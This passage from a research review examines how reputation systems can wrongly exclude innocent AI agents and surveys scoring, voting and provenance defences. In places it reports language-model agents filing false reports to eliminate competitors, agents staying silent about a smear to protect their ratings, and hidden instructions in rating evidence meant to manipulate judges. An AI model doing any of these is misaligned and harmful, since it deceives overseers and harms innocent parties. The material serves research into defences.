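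Undoing the damage is easier if the agent has kept the reasons for its judgment. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), researchers led a model into a wrong conclusion, compressed the conversation into a short memory, and then told the model it had made an error without giving the right answer. The model worked out the truth when the memory contained the original evidence, but confidently repeated its mistake when the memory contained only the conclusion. By the same logic, an agent that stores a low score without the reasons for it cannot recalculate the score when a complaint turns out to be false. The agents built by Ren and colleagues store each piece of gossip with its source, which would let them match a retraction to the report it withdraws.

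Deleting a memory removes it more reliably than correcting it. *Engram Injection* (2026) tested removable memories and found that deletion cut a model's recall of the selected facts from 98% to 1%, while its recall of the facts it was meant to keep stayed at 97%. When the researchers instead updated a fact with a dated replacement, the model could still give the old answer for the earlier date.

Yet an agent that has deleted both an accusation and its retraction will treat the next copy as new, and online rumours do return after months of near silence. Deletion would also destroy useful evidence if an unreliable agent had bought or forced the retraction. It is safer to keep the report, mark it as withdrawn and prevent it from influencing decisions, as Shen and colleagues' filter does. The agent can then recognise the accusation when it returns, and reconsider it if the retraction proves false.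 *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) proposes a similar separation between what an agent stores and what it uses to answer a particular question.

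## Why does a wrongly excluded agent stay excluded?

Exclusion makes it less likely that anyone will discover an accusation was false and correct it, because a wrongly excluded agent has no new dealings that could produce evidence to clear it. By contrast, an agent that others wrongly trust keeps working, so its faults come to light.

In the running example, reliable agents disappoint a client 10% of the time and unreliable ones 60%. Suppose a client deals repeatedly with each of 1,000 strangers, 900 of them reliable, and judges them only by its own experience. It permanently stops dealing with a stranger once it puts the probability that the stranger is unreliable above 0.50.

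| Dealings offered to each stranger | Reliable agents shut out (of 900) | Unreliable agents still trusted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 64 |
| 5 | 27 | 25 |
| 10 | 37 | 4 |
| No limit | 39 | 0 |

In the long run, every remaining mistake is a wrongful exclusion, even though the client reasons correctly. On average, it estimates a 0.72 probability that each of the 139 agents it excludes is unreliable, and 100 of them (72%) are, but it will never learn which 39 are reliable.

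Many of these mistakes come from stopping early. If the client had dealt five times with every stranger before deciding, it would have wrongly excluded about 8 reliable agents instead of 27, because about 20 that started badly would have recovered by the fifth job. But continuing risks more bad dealings, since after two in a row the next has a 50% chance of going badly too. The client would also have trusted 32 unreliable agents instead of 25, because some would have had a lucky run.

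A client also sees only some of its own mistakes. It notices when a partner it trusted lets it down, but it never finds out whether an agent it refused would have done good work. If it adjusts its threshold in response to the mistakes it sees, it will tend to become too strict.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) applied the idea to impressions of people. In its model, people are more likely to keep meeting someone they like, so bad first impressions last longer than good ones. Bad impressions are more likely to change when people meet often whether or not they like each other. By the same logic, a system that assigns agents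 to one another regardless of past ratings should correct more wrongful exclusions than a market where agents choose their partners.

A client can keep underrating a partner even if it doesn't refuse to use it completely. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which results vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A client tries a partner twice. If the average result is above zero, it gives the partner ten more jobs, and otherwise only one more. It then averages all the results. A partner whose first two results average +1 ends at 0.17 on average, because the ten later results outweigh the early luck. One that starts at −1 ends at −0.67 on average. Overall, 58.7% of partners end up with an average below their true value.

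Careful reasoning only partly fixes this. Denrell proves that clients that follow Bayes' rule still hold beliefs that are right on average. But if results and true quality both follow a normal distribution, and clients sample more after a good start, most clients end up estimating a partner's quality as below the average of all partners. A minority with very favourable estimates keeps the overall average right.

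Public ratings can have the same bias. Denrell cites research on online reviews in which customers avoid poorly reviewed products, so few people buy them and write reviews that could correct an unfair one. An agent with an unfairly low score in a shared registry could stay excluded for the same reason.

### How sharing opinions removes the second chance

Suppose 20 clients could each give a reliable stranger one job a week. The first client to try the stranger has two bad experiences, puts the probability that it is unreliable at 80%, and stops hiring it. If that client tells nobody, the other 19 try the stranger too, and in a typical week 17 of their jobs go well and two go badly. Anyone who combined these results with the first client's two failures would put the probability that the stranger is unreliable below 0.1%.

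If the first client instead warns the others and they all refuse, the estimate stays at 0.80. Two good jobs would lower it to 0.44, and the clients would start dealing with the stranger again. But no client has much reason to offer the first job, because it has a 50% chance of going badly and every other client would share the benefit of finding out. The first client's report was accurate but misleading, and sharing it removed the partners who would have discovered that.

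A wrongly excluded agent can stay excluded even if nobody treats popularity as evidence of quality. The model in *Information Sampling, Belief Synchronization, and Collective Illusions* assumes only that people are more likely to try popular options. If most people come to dislike the best option by chance, they are unlikely to try it again, so the shared mistake persists.

Le Mens, Denrell and colleagues (2019), in *Information Sampling, Judgment, and the Environment*, calculated how much an option's popularity affects what people eventually think of it. In their model, a client repeatedly chooses between two partners. Each result moves its estimate of the chosen partner a fraction *b* of the way towards that result. The client prefers partners it rates highly, with a sensitivity *s*, and partners with higher popularity *p*. Results have a variance of σ². If the partners are equally good,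 the client eventually underestimates partner 1 by an average of

$$\frac{sb}{2-b}\times\frac{\sigma^2}{1+e^{p_1-p_2}}$$

With *s* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and σ² = 4, the client underestimates two equally popular partners by 0.67 each. Suppose instead that partner 2 is popular enough that a client who rated both equally would choose it 7.4 times as often as partner 1. The client then underestimates partner 1 by 1.17 and partner 2 by only 0.16. Popularity raises the client's estimate of partner 2 because it makes the client more likely to try partner 2 again after a bad result.

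Le Mens and colleagues also studied repeat stays in a chain of more than 4,500 hotels. A hotel's popularity mainly raised the chance of a return visit among dissatisfied guests, the pattern that makes popularity protective. Under the researchers' model, popularity could have lowered ratings if it had mainly brought back satisfied guests. They add that their explanation matters less where people deal with something only once or twice. So in a market of strangers, an excluded agent's main problem is probably what clients have heard about it.

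### Joining in to protect one's own standing

Some agents may suspect that an excluded agent is innocent and still refuse to deal with it. Kuran and Sunstein describe why people go along with claims they doubt. When nearly everyone endorses a claim, only the doubters have to explain themselves, and at length, so many keep quiet or join in to be left alone. Others conform before there is any pressure. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may express concern in case the public later decides it was dangerous, which Kuran and Sunstein call "reputational insurance".

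People criticise doubters to improve their own standing, which makes the next doubter more cautious. New evidence can quickly end an information cascade, but it may do little to end a reputational cascade, because the participants weren't relying on evidence.

Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, asked why people would not only follow a norm they privately reject but also enforce it. They argued that people who conform for approval worry that others will see through them, so they criticise someone else to look sincere. They simulated 1,000 agents on a grid, each observing only its eight neighbours. Five were true believers who always followed the norm, and the other 995 were sceptics. In the case of exclusion, the norm would be to refuse to deal with a particular agent, C.

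Each sceptic had a strength of conviction between 0 and 0.38. It followed the norm if the share of its neighbours enforcing the norm, minus the share enforcing the opposite, was greater than its conviction. It enforced the norm only if this net share exceeded its conviction by more than 0.125, the added burden of enforcement.

Suppose three of a sceptic's eight neighbours are believers who press it to refuse C. The pressure is 3/8, or 0.375. A sceptic with a conviction of 0.30 stops dealing with C but doesn't criticise others. One with a conviction of 0.20 also criticises neighbours that still deal with C, which adds to the pressure on them. About two-thirds of the sceptics have weak enough convictions that they do this too. Soon the sceptics are enforcing the norm on one another, and C stays excluded even if the believers stop pressing.

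The cascade depended on the believers being close together. A sceptic next to a single believer faces a pressure of only 0.125, which is never enough to make it enforce the norm. Five scattered believers failed to start a cascade. Five believers also failed when every agent could observe every other, because they were then only 0.5% of the agents that each one could see. Long-distance links, which help rumours spread, made these cascades less likely. A small, closed group of agents may therefore be more prone to this kind of pressure than a large public forum, even though a forum spreads the original accusation further.

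Adding five equally stubborn opponents did not stop the cascade. More surprisingly, near-universal compliance collapsed when insincere enforcers could become sincere believers. In the model, believers stop enforcing once most of their neighbours comply, while insincere agents keep enforcing as long as they are under pressure. Centola and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism and concede that it may be nearly impossible to prove that people who support a norm in real life are insincere.

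### What AI agents would need for this to happen

Centola and colleagues' explanation relies on a fear of seeming insincere. AI agents may have no such fear, although language models could have picked up the behaviour from human writing.

An agent that doesn't seek approval can still have reason to avoid the accused if its goals depend on its own rating. Suppose a job with the accused agent is worth 5 units to a client, but others lower their ratings of anyone who deals with the accused. The lower rating would reduce the client's future business, worth 200 units, by 5%, or 10 units. The client therefore refuses the job even if it is certain that the accused is innocent.

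Votes on speakers can silence defenders in the same way. On Microsoft's test platform, where votes affected access to tools, the agent that objected to the smear received more downvotes than upvotes. An agent trained on rewards that include its reputation, like the programs built by Wu and Silva, could learn not to object. A language model that gets no further training when its score changes would have to connect the lower score with its objection and act on that.

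Secret voting would help distinguish agents that believe an accusation from those that go along with it to protect themselves. Centola and colleagues cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people publicly agreed with a group's answer they knew was wrong, but stopped doing so when they could answer anonymously. If agents defended an accused peer more often in a secret ballot than in a public one, that would suggest ratings were keeping them from voicing their doubts.

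### Errors in credit reports

Shared records about people provide better data on lasting exclusion than any existing study of AI agents. Lenders consult credit reports, which record a person's borrowing and bill payments, so one mistake in a report can affect many decisions.

In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), 1,001 people checked 2,968 of their credit reports from the three major agencies. The FTC chose participants to match the general public in demographics and credit scores. A study associate helped them look for errors, and the FTC encouraged them to dispute any that could affect their credit.

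| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found an error that might affect their credit score | about 25% |
| Had an error corrected after a dispute | about 20% |
| Saw their score change | slightly over 10% |
| Saw it change by more than 25 points | about 5% |
| Saw it change by more than 100 points | 0.4% |

Errors in credit reports were common, but most had little effect. The FTC concluded that 5% of consumers had errors that could make them pay more for products such as car loans and insurance. Four in five people who filed a dispute got some change to their report.

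These figures describe errors that people noticed and wanted to fix. People have little reason to dispute a mistake in their own favour, so the study can't show whether credit reports wrongly harm people more often than they wrongly help them. Participants also had expert help, so people checking alone would probably find fewer errors.

In 2015, the FTC followed up with participants who had reported an unresolved error. According to the trade news site insideARM, most of them still believed that at least one disputed item was wrong. Some may have been mistaken, but the dispute process had either left real errors in place or failed to explain why the records were right.

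The FTC told Congress that US law requires anyone who refuses a person credit or a job because of a credit report to notify that person, who can then get a free copy of the report and dispute it. However, the notice comes after the refusal, and the person still has to find the error and start the dispute.

### The construction blacklist

Workers on a secret list kept for British construction companies had no such notice. According to *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013), a report by the House of Commons Scottish Affairs Committee, the Consulting Association, run by Ian Kerr, held files from 1993 on people whom its member companies considered unsuitable. Members supplied information and paid an annual fee, plus £1.00 to £2.20 for each job applicant's name they checked against the files. Staff destroyed the lists of submitted names at the end of each day.

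The association started with the files of an earlier industry group, which it bought for £10,000, although some members objected that the files contained political information they would not have recorded themselves. Some cards had entries from the 1970s, so a remark could stay on a worker's file for decades and outlast the organisation that first recorded it.

According to the trade union GMB (2016), the database eventually covered 3,213 construction workers and environmental activists, and 44 companies used it. The Scottish Affairs Committee published extracts that its chair had selected from the files he had time to read, so they show what kinds of entry existed but not how common each was. Many of the extracts concerned trade union work, complaints about safety or left-wing politics. Others were about relatives and associates, including a guess that one man was another's son. The committee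 called many of the entries "little more than gossip", and some were marked as unconfirmed.

The files also recorded refusals. One man's card recorded that he had gone along with events during a dispute but had not been in the front line. It then listed seven companies that had not employed him between 2001 and 2008. All seven may have been reacting to the same mild remark, but the next company to check would have seen seven refusals as well as the remark. If a reputation system logs rejections without their reasons, agents can likewise count one piece of evidence several times.

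Even good first-hand evidence did not always help. In 2005 a company turned down a man who had worked for it for six years through subcontractors. A project manager who was his friend told him that he had failed the company's security check, and described him as one of its best workers. The company's recorded response was "note and monitor". Unlike most excluded workers, this man had kept producing evidence in his favour, because subcontractors continued to hire him. He also learned about the check only because the project manager was his friend.

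Accurate reports can also lead to wrongful exclusion. Hazards' *All fired up* (2009) describes Dave Smith, a worker whose 36-page file, by his account, was entirely about safety. Smith had campaigned for safer sites, so its entries could be accurate. Excluding him was still wrong because raising safety concerns is not a fault in a worker, and more accurate files would not have prevented it. Checking whether a report is true therefore protects an agent only if the reported conduct would be a good reason to refuse them.

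The list ended when the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, raided the association in 2009 after allegations of blacklisting. The committee doubted that the companies would have stopped otherwise. ENR's *Why U.K. Contractors Will Pay Millions to Blacklisted Workers* reports that the regulator had taken 3,848 phone calls about the list and given 442 people copies of their data. Regulations in 2010 banned such lists.

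Compensation took years longer. Eight contractors apologised and agreed to a compensation scheme, and in 2016 GMB settled the claims of 116 members for £5.4 million plus legal costs. Leigh Day, a law firm that represented claimants, reports in *Blacklisted workers win compensation and apology from construction companies* that 771 workers, or 24% of the people listed, successfully claimed a total of around £75 million. Individual settlements ranged from £10,000 to £200,000.

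Before the raid, workers on the list had no right to see or challenge what it contained. Even if they had seen their files, they might not have been able to clear their names. A worker accused of taking part in a particular strike could try to prove that he was elsewhere, but one entry was only "bad all round", which left nothing specific to disprove.

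## Can agents weigh reports so that one false report does little harm?

When an accused agent cannot see or disprove a charge, what happens to it depends on how much weight other agents give the charge. They can wait for more complaints, compare complaints with praise, discount reports from agents they distrust, or check whether several reports share a source. These methods can protect an innocent agent from a single false report, but most also delay accurate warnings, and a group of liars can defeat several of them.

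### Waiting for more complaints

Suppose a stranger has dealt with ten partners who all report honestly, and the network excludes the stranger once enough of them complain. As in the running example, a reliable agent disappoints 10% of its partners and an unreliable one 60%.

| Complaints needed to exclude | Reliable agents excluded | Unreliable agents excluded | Average dealings before an unreliable agent reaches the limit |
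|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | over 99.9% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 26% | 99.8% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 7% | 99% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 94% to 95% | 6.7 |

Refusing a stranger after four bad reports makes few mistakes of either kind. Bayes' rule gives the same limit for an agent that has heard from all ten partners and refuses when the probability that the stranger is unreliable exceeds 0.50. That probability is 0.53 after four bad reports and six good ones, but only 0.08 after three bad and seven good. However, an unreliable agent lets down four partners before the rule protects anyone.

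One liar does little harm under this rule, but the protection fades quickly as more of the ten partners lie.

| Partners that lie about a reliable agent | Chance that a rule of four excludes it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 4 | 100% |

If listeners exclude an agent after four complaints, four colluders can exclude anyone, and so can one liar with four accounts. Repeated complaints can do much of the same damage even when nobody lies. If three agents repeat every complaint and listeners count all four messages, the rule works as if it required only one complaint and excludes 65% of reliable agents.

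A fixed limit on complaints is also unfair to busy agents. An agent that satisfies nine partners in ten has a 75% chance of collecting at least four complaints if it has 50 partners. To avoid this, a network has to count good reports too.

### Scoring praise as well as complaints

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to do so. If an agent has *g* good reports and *b* bad ones, its score is

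$$\frac{g+1}{g+b+2}$$

The score estimates how often the agent's future dealings will go well. It is the average of a beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a proportion. An agent with seven good reports and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.80. An agent with no reports scores 0.50.

Cairn, the shared rating system built by Chard and colleagues, adds a further safeguard. It pulls the Beta score towards 0.50 when there is little evidence:

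$$\text{score}=c\mu+(1-c)\tfrac12,\qquad c=\frac{n}{n+3}$$

Here μ (mu) is the Beta score, *n* is the total weight of the ratings and *c* is the system's confidence. The next table shows how far a score would fall under each method after recent false ratings that each give the lowest possible mark.

| Agent and method | No false ratings | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, plain Beta score | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
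| Newcomer, Cairn | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Ten perfect ratings, plain Beta score | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Ten perfect ratings, Cairn | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

One false report harms newcomers most, because they have no good record to offset it. Cairn's adjustment reduces this harm, but it weakens an honest warning about a newcomer by the same amount. The newcomer's score after one false rating is 0.46, so a client that requires at least 0.50 would still reject it. The adjustment therefore helps only if clients also look at the confidence, which Cairn reports with the score.

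Jøsang and Ismail require that nobody count the same feedback twice, but the formula cannot detect copies. If three agents repeat one complaint, a newcomer's plain score falls to 0.17, just as it would after four separate failures.

### Discounting doubtful reporters

Jøsang and Ismail also give less weight to feedback from agents with weak reputations. For a report of one bad dealing, their formula reduces to

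$$\text{weight}=\frac{2g}{2g+3b+6}$$

where *g* and *b* are now the good and bad reports about the reporter. A complaint from an agent with 18 good reports and two bad ones counts as 0.75 of a complaint. If the reporter has three of each, its complaint counts as 0.29. A complaint from an agent with no record counts for nothing, so a liar gains nothing by opening new accounts to complain from.

The formula gives no weight to an honest newcomer's warnings until other agents have rated the newcomer, so a cheat can target clients that have just joined. It can also discount the wrong agents, because it uses the reporter's reputation as a trading partner. An excellent supplier may lie about its rivals, and an incompetent one may describe its own dealings truthfully, as the faulty agents in Chard and colleagues' simulations did. Keeping a separate record of the accuracy of each agent's past reports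 would avoid this problem. Jøsang and Ismail illustrate their formulas with calculated examples but do not test them against liars.

### Letting old reports fade

The Beta model assumes that an agent's chance of success never changes (ElSalamouny et al., 2009), so designers often make old reports count for less. Whether this also gives a wrongly excluded agent a second chance depends on how the reports lose weight over time.

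In Jøsang and Ismail's version, each new report reduces the weight of earlier ones. An excluded agent receives no new reports, so its score never changes. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) instead reduces the weight of good and bad evidence at the same rate over time. The evidence becomes less certain, but the ratio of good to bad stays the same, so an inactive agent's score doesn't change either.

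Cairn halves the weight of every rating every three days, so scores drift back towards 0.50. An agent with ten of the lowest ratings starts at 0.18, reaches 0.28 after three days and 0.44 after nine. But without a good rating it never quite reaches 0.50, so a client that requires 0.50 will always refuse it. Fading therefore helps only if some clients are willing to give work to agents slightly below 0.50. It also lets an agent that really did cheat recover on the same schedule by waiting.

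### What happened when simulated agents lied

Chard and colleagues tested their scoring in simulations, using types of attack from a survey by Hoffman et al. (2009). When raters were truthful, the final score of an agent that answered correctly only some of the time differed from its true success rate by 0.017 on average.

Slanderers, which gave every peer the lowest rating, caused almost no false alarms about honest agents while they were a minority. As their number approached that of the honest raters, the system began to flag nearly every honest agent. A rule that flags scores below 0.50 would explain this sudden failure. When 40% of the ratings of a perfect agent are slander, its Beta score settles near 0.60, and at 50% it settles at 0.50. The score depends on the share of ratings, so a minority that rates more often, or through more accounts, could have the same effect. The simulations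 did not include attackers that create extra accounts, which Chard and colleagues describe as a fundamental threat.

How agents chose their partners mattered just as much. The researchers used F1 to measure how well the scores identified liars. F1 is 1 if the system finds every liar and flags nobody else.

| How agents chose partners | F1 for identifying liars |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| More often if the score was higher | 0.94 |
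| Only if the score was at least 0.50, with enough ratings | 0.07 |

The first two methods kept sending some work to agents with low scores, which produced the evidence needed to judge them. The strict filter stopped that work, so the scores no longer separated liars from honest agents. The filter's low F1 reflects this and doesn't mean that liars received many jobs. Random assignment identified liars best but exposed the most clients to them.

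Warnings can also fail to reach the clients that need them. Cairn lets an agent describe a task and search for something that has handled similar work. In a test on real ratings of tools and data sources, the right one appeared in the top five results 34% of the time if its ratings were mostly negative, and 72% of the time otherwise. So an agent that finds no complaints in such a search should not assume there are none.

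### Starting from agents already known to be trustworthy

Another approach is to let trust spread outward from a few known agents. In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, developed this method for file-sharing networks, where malicious members passed off fake files as real ones. Each member *i* subtracts its bad dealings with member *j* from its good ones and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides its trust among the others in proportion to these totals. If *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the share that *i* gives to *j*, the trust in *j* is

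$$t_j=(1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}t_i+a\,p_j$$

The first part gives more weight to the opinions of members that others trust. The second part returns a fixed share of trust, *a*, to the members trusted from the start, which *p* identifies. Kamvar and colleagues call these members essential.

A network of four agents shows why. P has had 90% of its good dealings with C, which is innocent, and 10% with X. C trusts only P. X and Y collude and vouch only for each other. The table uses *a* = 0.2.

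| Trusted starting point | Trust in P | Trust in C | Trust in X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| P | 47% | 34% | 19% |
| P, after it wrongly blames C and stops trusting it | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| X | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Without a starting point, trust that reaches X and Y never leaves them. Starting from P prevents this, but also makes P's mistakes very harmful to C.

EigenTrust counts negative totals as zero, so X cannot lower C's score by inventing bad dealings with it. But the rule also discards honest complaints. A member that C had cheated could only withhold its trust, and the result would look the same as if the two had never met.

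In simulations where 40% of members were malicious and vouched for one another, EigenTrust cut the share of downloads that were fake from about 87% to about 10%. Honest members' mistakes accounted for many of the remaining fake downloads. The experiments counted fake downloads, so they don't show how many honest members got fewer download requests.

Kamvar and colleagues also sent 10% of downloads to members with no trust, so that newcomers could earn some. This would also give a wrongly excluded agent a chance to regain trust. But an attacker could fill this group with thousands of new accounts, and honest newcomers would then almost never be chosen.

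Attackers did better when some supplied genuine files to earn trust and then vouched for others that supplied only fakes. For about 500 genuine uploads, they got around 5,000 downloads of fake files, twice as many as when each attacker mixed real and fake files. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues likewise found that EigenTrust worked well against three kinds of coalition but poorly against one that combined two kinds of malicious member.

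### Penalising false reports

Security researchers use the term "bad-mouthing" for false ratings meant to harm a good agent. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) treats the effect of a single liar as negligible, but not that of a colluding group. Its defence gives second-hand reports less weight than first-hand evidence. This protects an agent among partners that already know it, but strangers have no first-hand evidence about it, so even a single liar can harm a newcomer.

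Another defence is to judge reporters by their past accuracy. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) describes a model that groups connected devices and accepts recommendations only from devices that have made accurate ones before. That should stop habitual liars, but a device could report honestly for months and then lie once about an important rival.

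*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) presents a mechanism that, under strict assumptions, limits the damage from lies by recording at most one false complaint from each malicious client. It assumes that a provider knows when it has delivered good work and that honest clients never complain about good work, so a client's first false complaint exposes it as malicious. It also assumes that clients cannot easily change identity. Agents often violate the last two assumptions, because an honest client can blame the wrong agent for a failure and new accounts are easy to create.

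Experiments with language models show why reporters need some accountability. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three competitive settings: marketing on social media, rival chatbot services and a shared fishery. Half the agents were badly behaved. Some of these ran on a model the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and at first a single report removed the accused agent.

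In the marketing and chatbot settings, the badly behaved agents filed false reports to remove competitors, although nobody had told the specially trained ones to. The rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the specially trained agents mostly reported accurately. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that accurate reporting served these agents' interests, because removing a rival that overfished left more fish for everyone else.

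Ye and Steinhardt then estimated each agent's reliability over time and applied growing penalties for repeated false reports. Their best mechanism removed half as many good agents as the original rule while catching the same share of bad ones. This evidence is unusually direct because it measures wrongful removal by language-model agents. However, no version was best in every setting. The results also depend on another language model's judgments of which agents had broken the rules, which matched those of a more expensive judge for 81% to 89% of the agents.

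Penalties may also discourage honest agents from reporting when they are unsure. In the running example, a partner still has a 60% chance of being reliable after a single bad experience. If the network treats any complaint about a reliable agent as false, an honest witness who reports that experience has a 60% chance of making a "false" complaint and risking a penalty. The penalty should therefore depend on whether the reported event happened, not on whether the accused is unreliable.

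Agents can also check reports. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, two planted attackers invented criticism, which more capable models usually discounted after comparing public messages. But the attackers also refused to help anyone, which gave the other agents good reason to distrust them. A helpful agent that lied about one rival would be harder to spot.

### Hiding votes until everyone has voted

If agents vote on an accusation one after another, early votes can influence later ones. A network can prevent this by keeping votes secret until the deadline. In one version, each voter first submits a cryptographic hash of its vote, which commits the voter to that vote without revealing it.

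In the earlier cascade model, a majority of separate trials was far more accurate than a network whose agents saw earlier choices, so keeping votes secret could help a lot. But it doesn't help if all the voters have already heard the same false report.

Johnson tested secret voting as part of a system for deciding what information to add to a shared knowledge base. The simulation had 100 simple programs, 10 of which copied the voter with the highest reputation whenever they could see its vote. It measured precision, the share of accepted items that were good.

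| Simulated population | Precision with hidden votes | Precision with visible votes | Good items rejected, hidden | Good items rejected, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% honest | 82.6% | 74.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% honest | 80.7% | 72.1% | 2.7% | 1.7% |

Hiding votes raised precision by 8.2 and 8.6 percentage points, more than any other part of the system that Johnson tested. The gain came from accepting fewer bad items, but the system also rejected slightly more good items, which is the closest equivalent here to wrongful exclusion. The simulation therefore supports hidden voting as a defence against wrongful inclusion, but the argument that it protects innocent agents still depends on the cascade model.

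The programs voted on information, not on one another. Johnson's design also includes penalties that rise from warnings to bans, but no program broke enough rules to receive one, and removing the penalties changed nothing. The paper reports wrongful punishment rates of 3.3% and 6.8%, but these conflict with its statement that no penalty was triggered, so they are not evidence of how often such a system would punish the innocent.

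Secret voting also takes time. If agents act every five minutes and voting stays open for an hour, a cheat has 12 more rounds to find victims. A platform could warn everyone that a vote is under way, but the warning would spread the accusation before anyone had judged it.

### Counting sources instead of messages

None of these methods can reliably stop double counting unless agents know where reports came from. Suppose each report carries the original observer's digital signature and the number of the job it describes, and agents keep both when they forward it. Agent D, which heard one story from A, B and C, would then see the same signature and job number three times and count the story once.

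Habiba and Khan (2025), in *Revisiting Gossip Protocols*, propose something similar for AI agents. Agents would pass on each claim with details of its source and their confidence in the claim. Listeners would accept the claim only if it passed checks or several peers supported it. Habiba and Khan report no experiments, and they call secure gossip an open research problem. Support from several peers adds little if they all heard the claim from the same agent.

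Requiring provenance need not slow an honest warning much, because a signature can be sent with the message. The main drawback is that some genuine warnings will lack the required record. A victim may have no receipt, or may fear retaliation if it signs. Provenance also doesn't stop a real client from lying, since a receipt proves that a job took place but not that it went badly.

Requiring proof of payment makes false ratings more expensive. On ERC-8004, the public registries for rating agents, reviewers can attach such proof, but Xiong and colleagues found that feedback was rarely tied to a verifiable transaction. At the median cost they reported on Ethereum, four false ratings would cost about 22 cents. If each rating also required a separate $2 job, four would cost more than $8.

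### Are the sources really separate?

Different signatures may still belong to one party. Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers in the registries and then removed their feedback.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents left with no valid feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

On two of the three, the clean-up left most rated agents with no reputation. That would prevent many fabricated reports from doing harm, but it would also leave clients little evidence to help them avoid a cheat. These measurements come from real accounts and don't show how well such a filter protects the falsely accused.

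Making extra accounts unprofitable from the start is safer. Kamvar and colleagues suggested requiring each new member to solve a puzzle that computers cannot, but this would also exclude legitimate members in a network of computers. Johnson gives newcomers a small fixed voting weight and lets them review others only after they have built a record. This does not limit the number of accounts. If a newcomer's vote counted for 0.05 of a full member's, an attacker with 100 new accounts would have as much weight as five full members. Johnson therefore also recommends registration costs for operators and limits on how quickly they can create accounts.

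Even agents with different owners can make the same mistakes. Under the earlier formula for correlated opinions, four reports with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.6 independent ones. A network could group reports by operator, payment account and underlying model, and give each group less weight than the same number of independent reports. It would need to estimate the correlation from cases where the truth was later established, because honest agents also agree when they are all correct.

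Community Notes on X tests for something close to independence by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe its model of how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_uf_n$$

The terms are raters' general tendency to rate notes well, the individual rater's generosity, the note's helpfulness, and the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. If a note is popular only with raters who share its viewpoint, the last term accounts for its high ratings and its helpfulness term stays low. A reputation system could treat accusations the same way, so ten complaints from one clique would count for less than three from agents that rarely agree.

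With this approach, some warnings would arrive late and others would not arrive at all. According to figures cited by Truong and colleagues, only 8.3% of proposed notes were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. In their own simulations with realistic rating patterns, the algorithm consistently withheld more than 40% of helpful notes. When about 12% of raters always marked helpful notes down, the algorithm withheld every helpful note.

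The system tries to remove bad raters by checking who disagrees with its decisions. Once there are enough bad raters, they can change the decisions to match their own ratings, so this check no longer identifies them. In a reputation system, an unreliable agent's allies could use this weakness to block accurate complaints about that agent. The same problem affects any system that rates reporters by how often they agree with the majority, including Johnson's. Checking reports against receipts, logs or test results avoids the problem where such evidence exists.

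### Sharing evidence instead of verdicts

A message that only calls an agent "unreliable" gives the listener nothing to check. If the message instead says that the agent missed a deadline on a particular job and attaches the log, the listener can decide whether the agent was at fault and whether the failure matters for the task at hand. The listener can also tell when two such complaints describe the same event, even if neither is signed.

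Cairn keeps the events behind each score, and raters can add a description of the task, a written reason and a list of what went wrong. Once it has at least three events, it also writes a summary. Each highlight in the summary must cite a real event, and Cairn rejects summaries with invented citations. This prevents the summary from adding new accusations, but it can still repeat a false rating, because that rating is a real event in the log. Chard and colleagues' simulations tested the scores, not whether agents that read the reasons would recognise slander.

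Evidence takes longer to read than a score and may reveal a client's private data. It can also contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate the agent reading it. Cairn's rating guide requires its automatic judge to give such content the lowest score, but Chard and colleagues acknowledge that short phrases can sway automatic judges.

### Limiting how far a report travels

Finally, a network can limit how many times in succession agents may forward a report. In one earlier example, each teller informed ten others and produced an average of 1.2 new tellers, so a story could keep growing. If agents may forward it only twice in succession, the expected number of tellers is 1 + 1.2 + 1.44, or 3.64, and they inform about 36 others.

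In a network of 1,000, a false accusation would therefore reach fewer than 4% of members, but so would an accurate warning about a thief. The forwarding limit also fails if an agent rewrites the story and sends it as a new report, or if one post on a popular forum reaches everyone at once. Such limits seem to be untested as a defence against false accusations among AI agents.

A rule with fewer drawbacks than a strict limit on forwarding would let agents forward a link to the original report but not a rewritten copy. Every reader could then see who made the claim and whether that agent had withdrawn it, and a warning could still reach the whole network. A strict limit could also leave less gossip than stable cooperation requires in Kawakatsu and colleagues' model. That would protect innocent members from rumours but give all members less reason to behave well.

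## Do proof, juries and appeals protect innocent agents?

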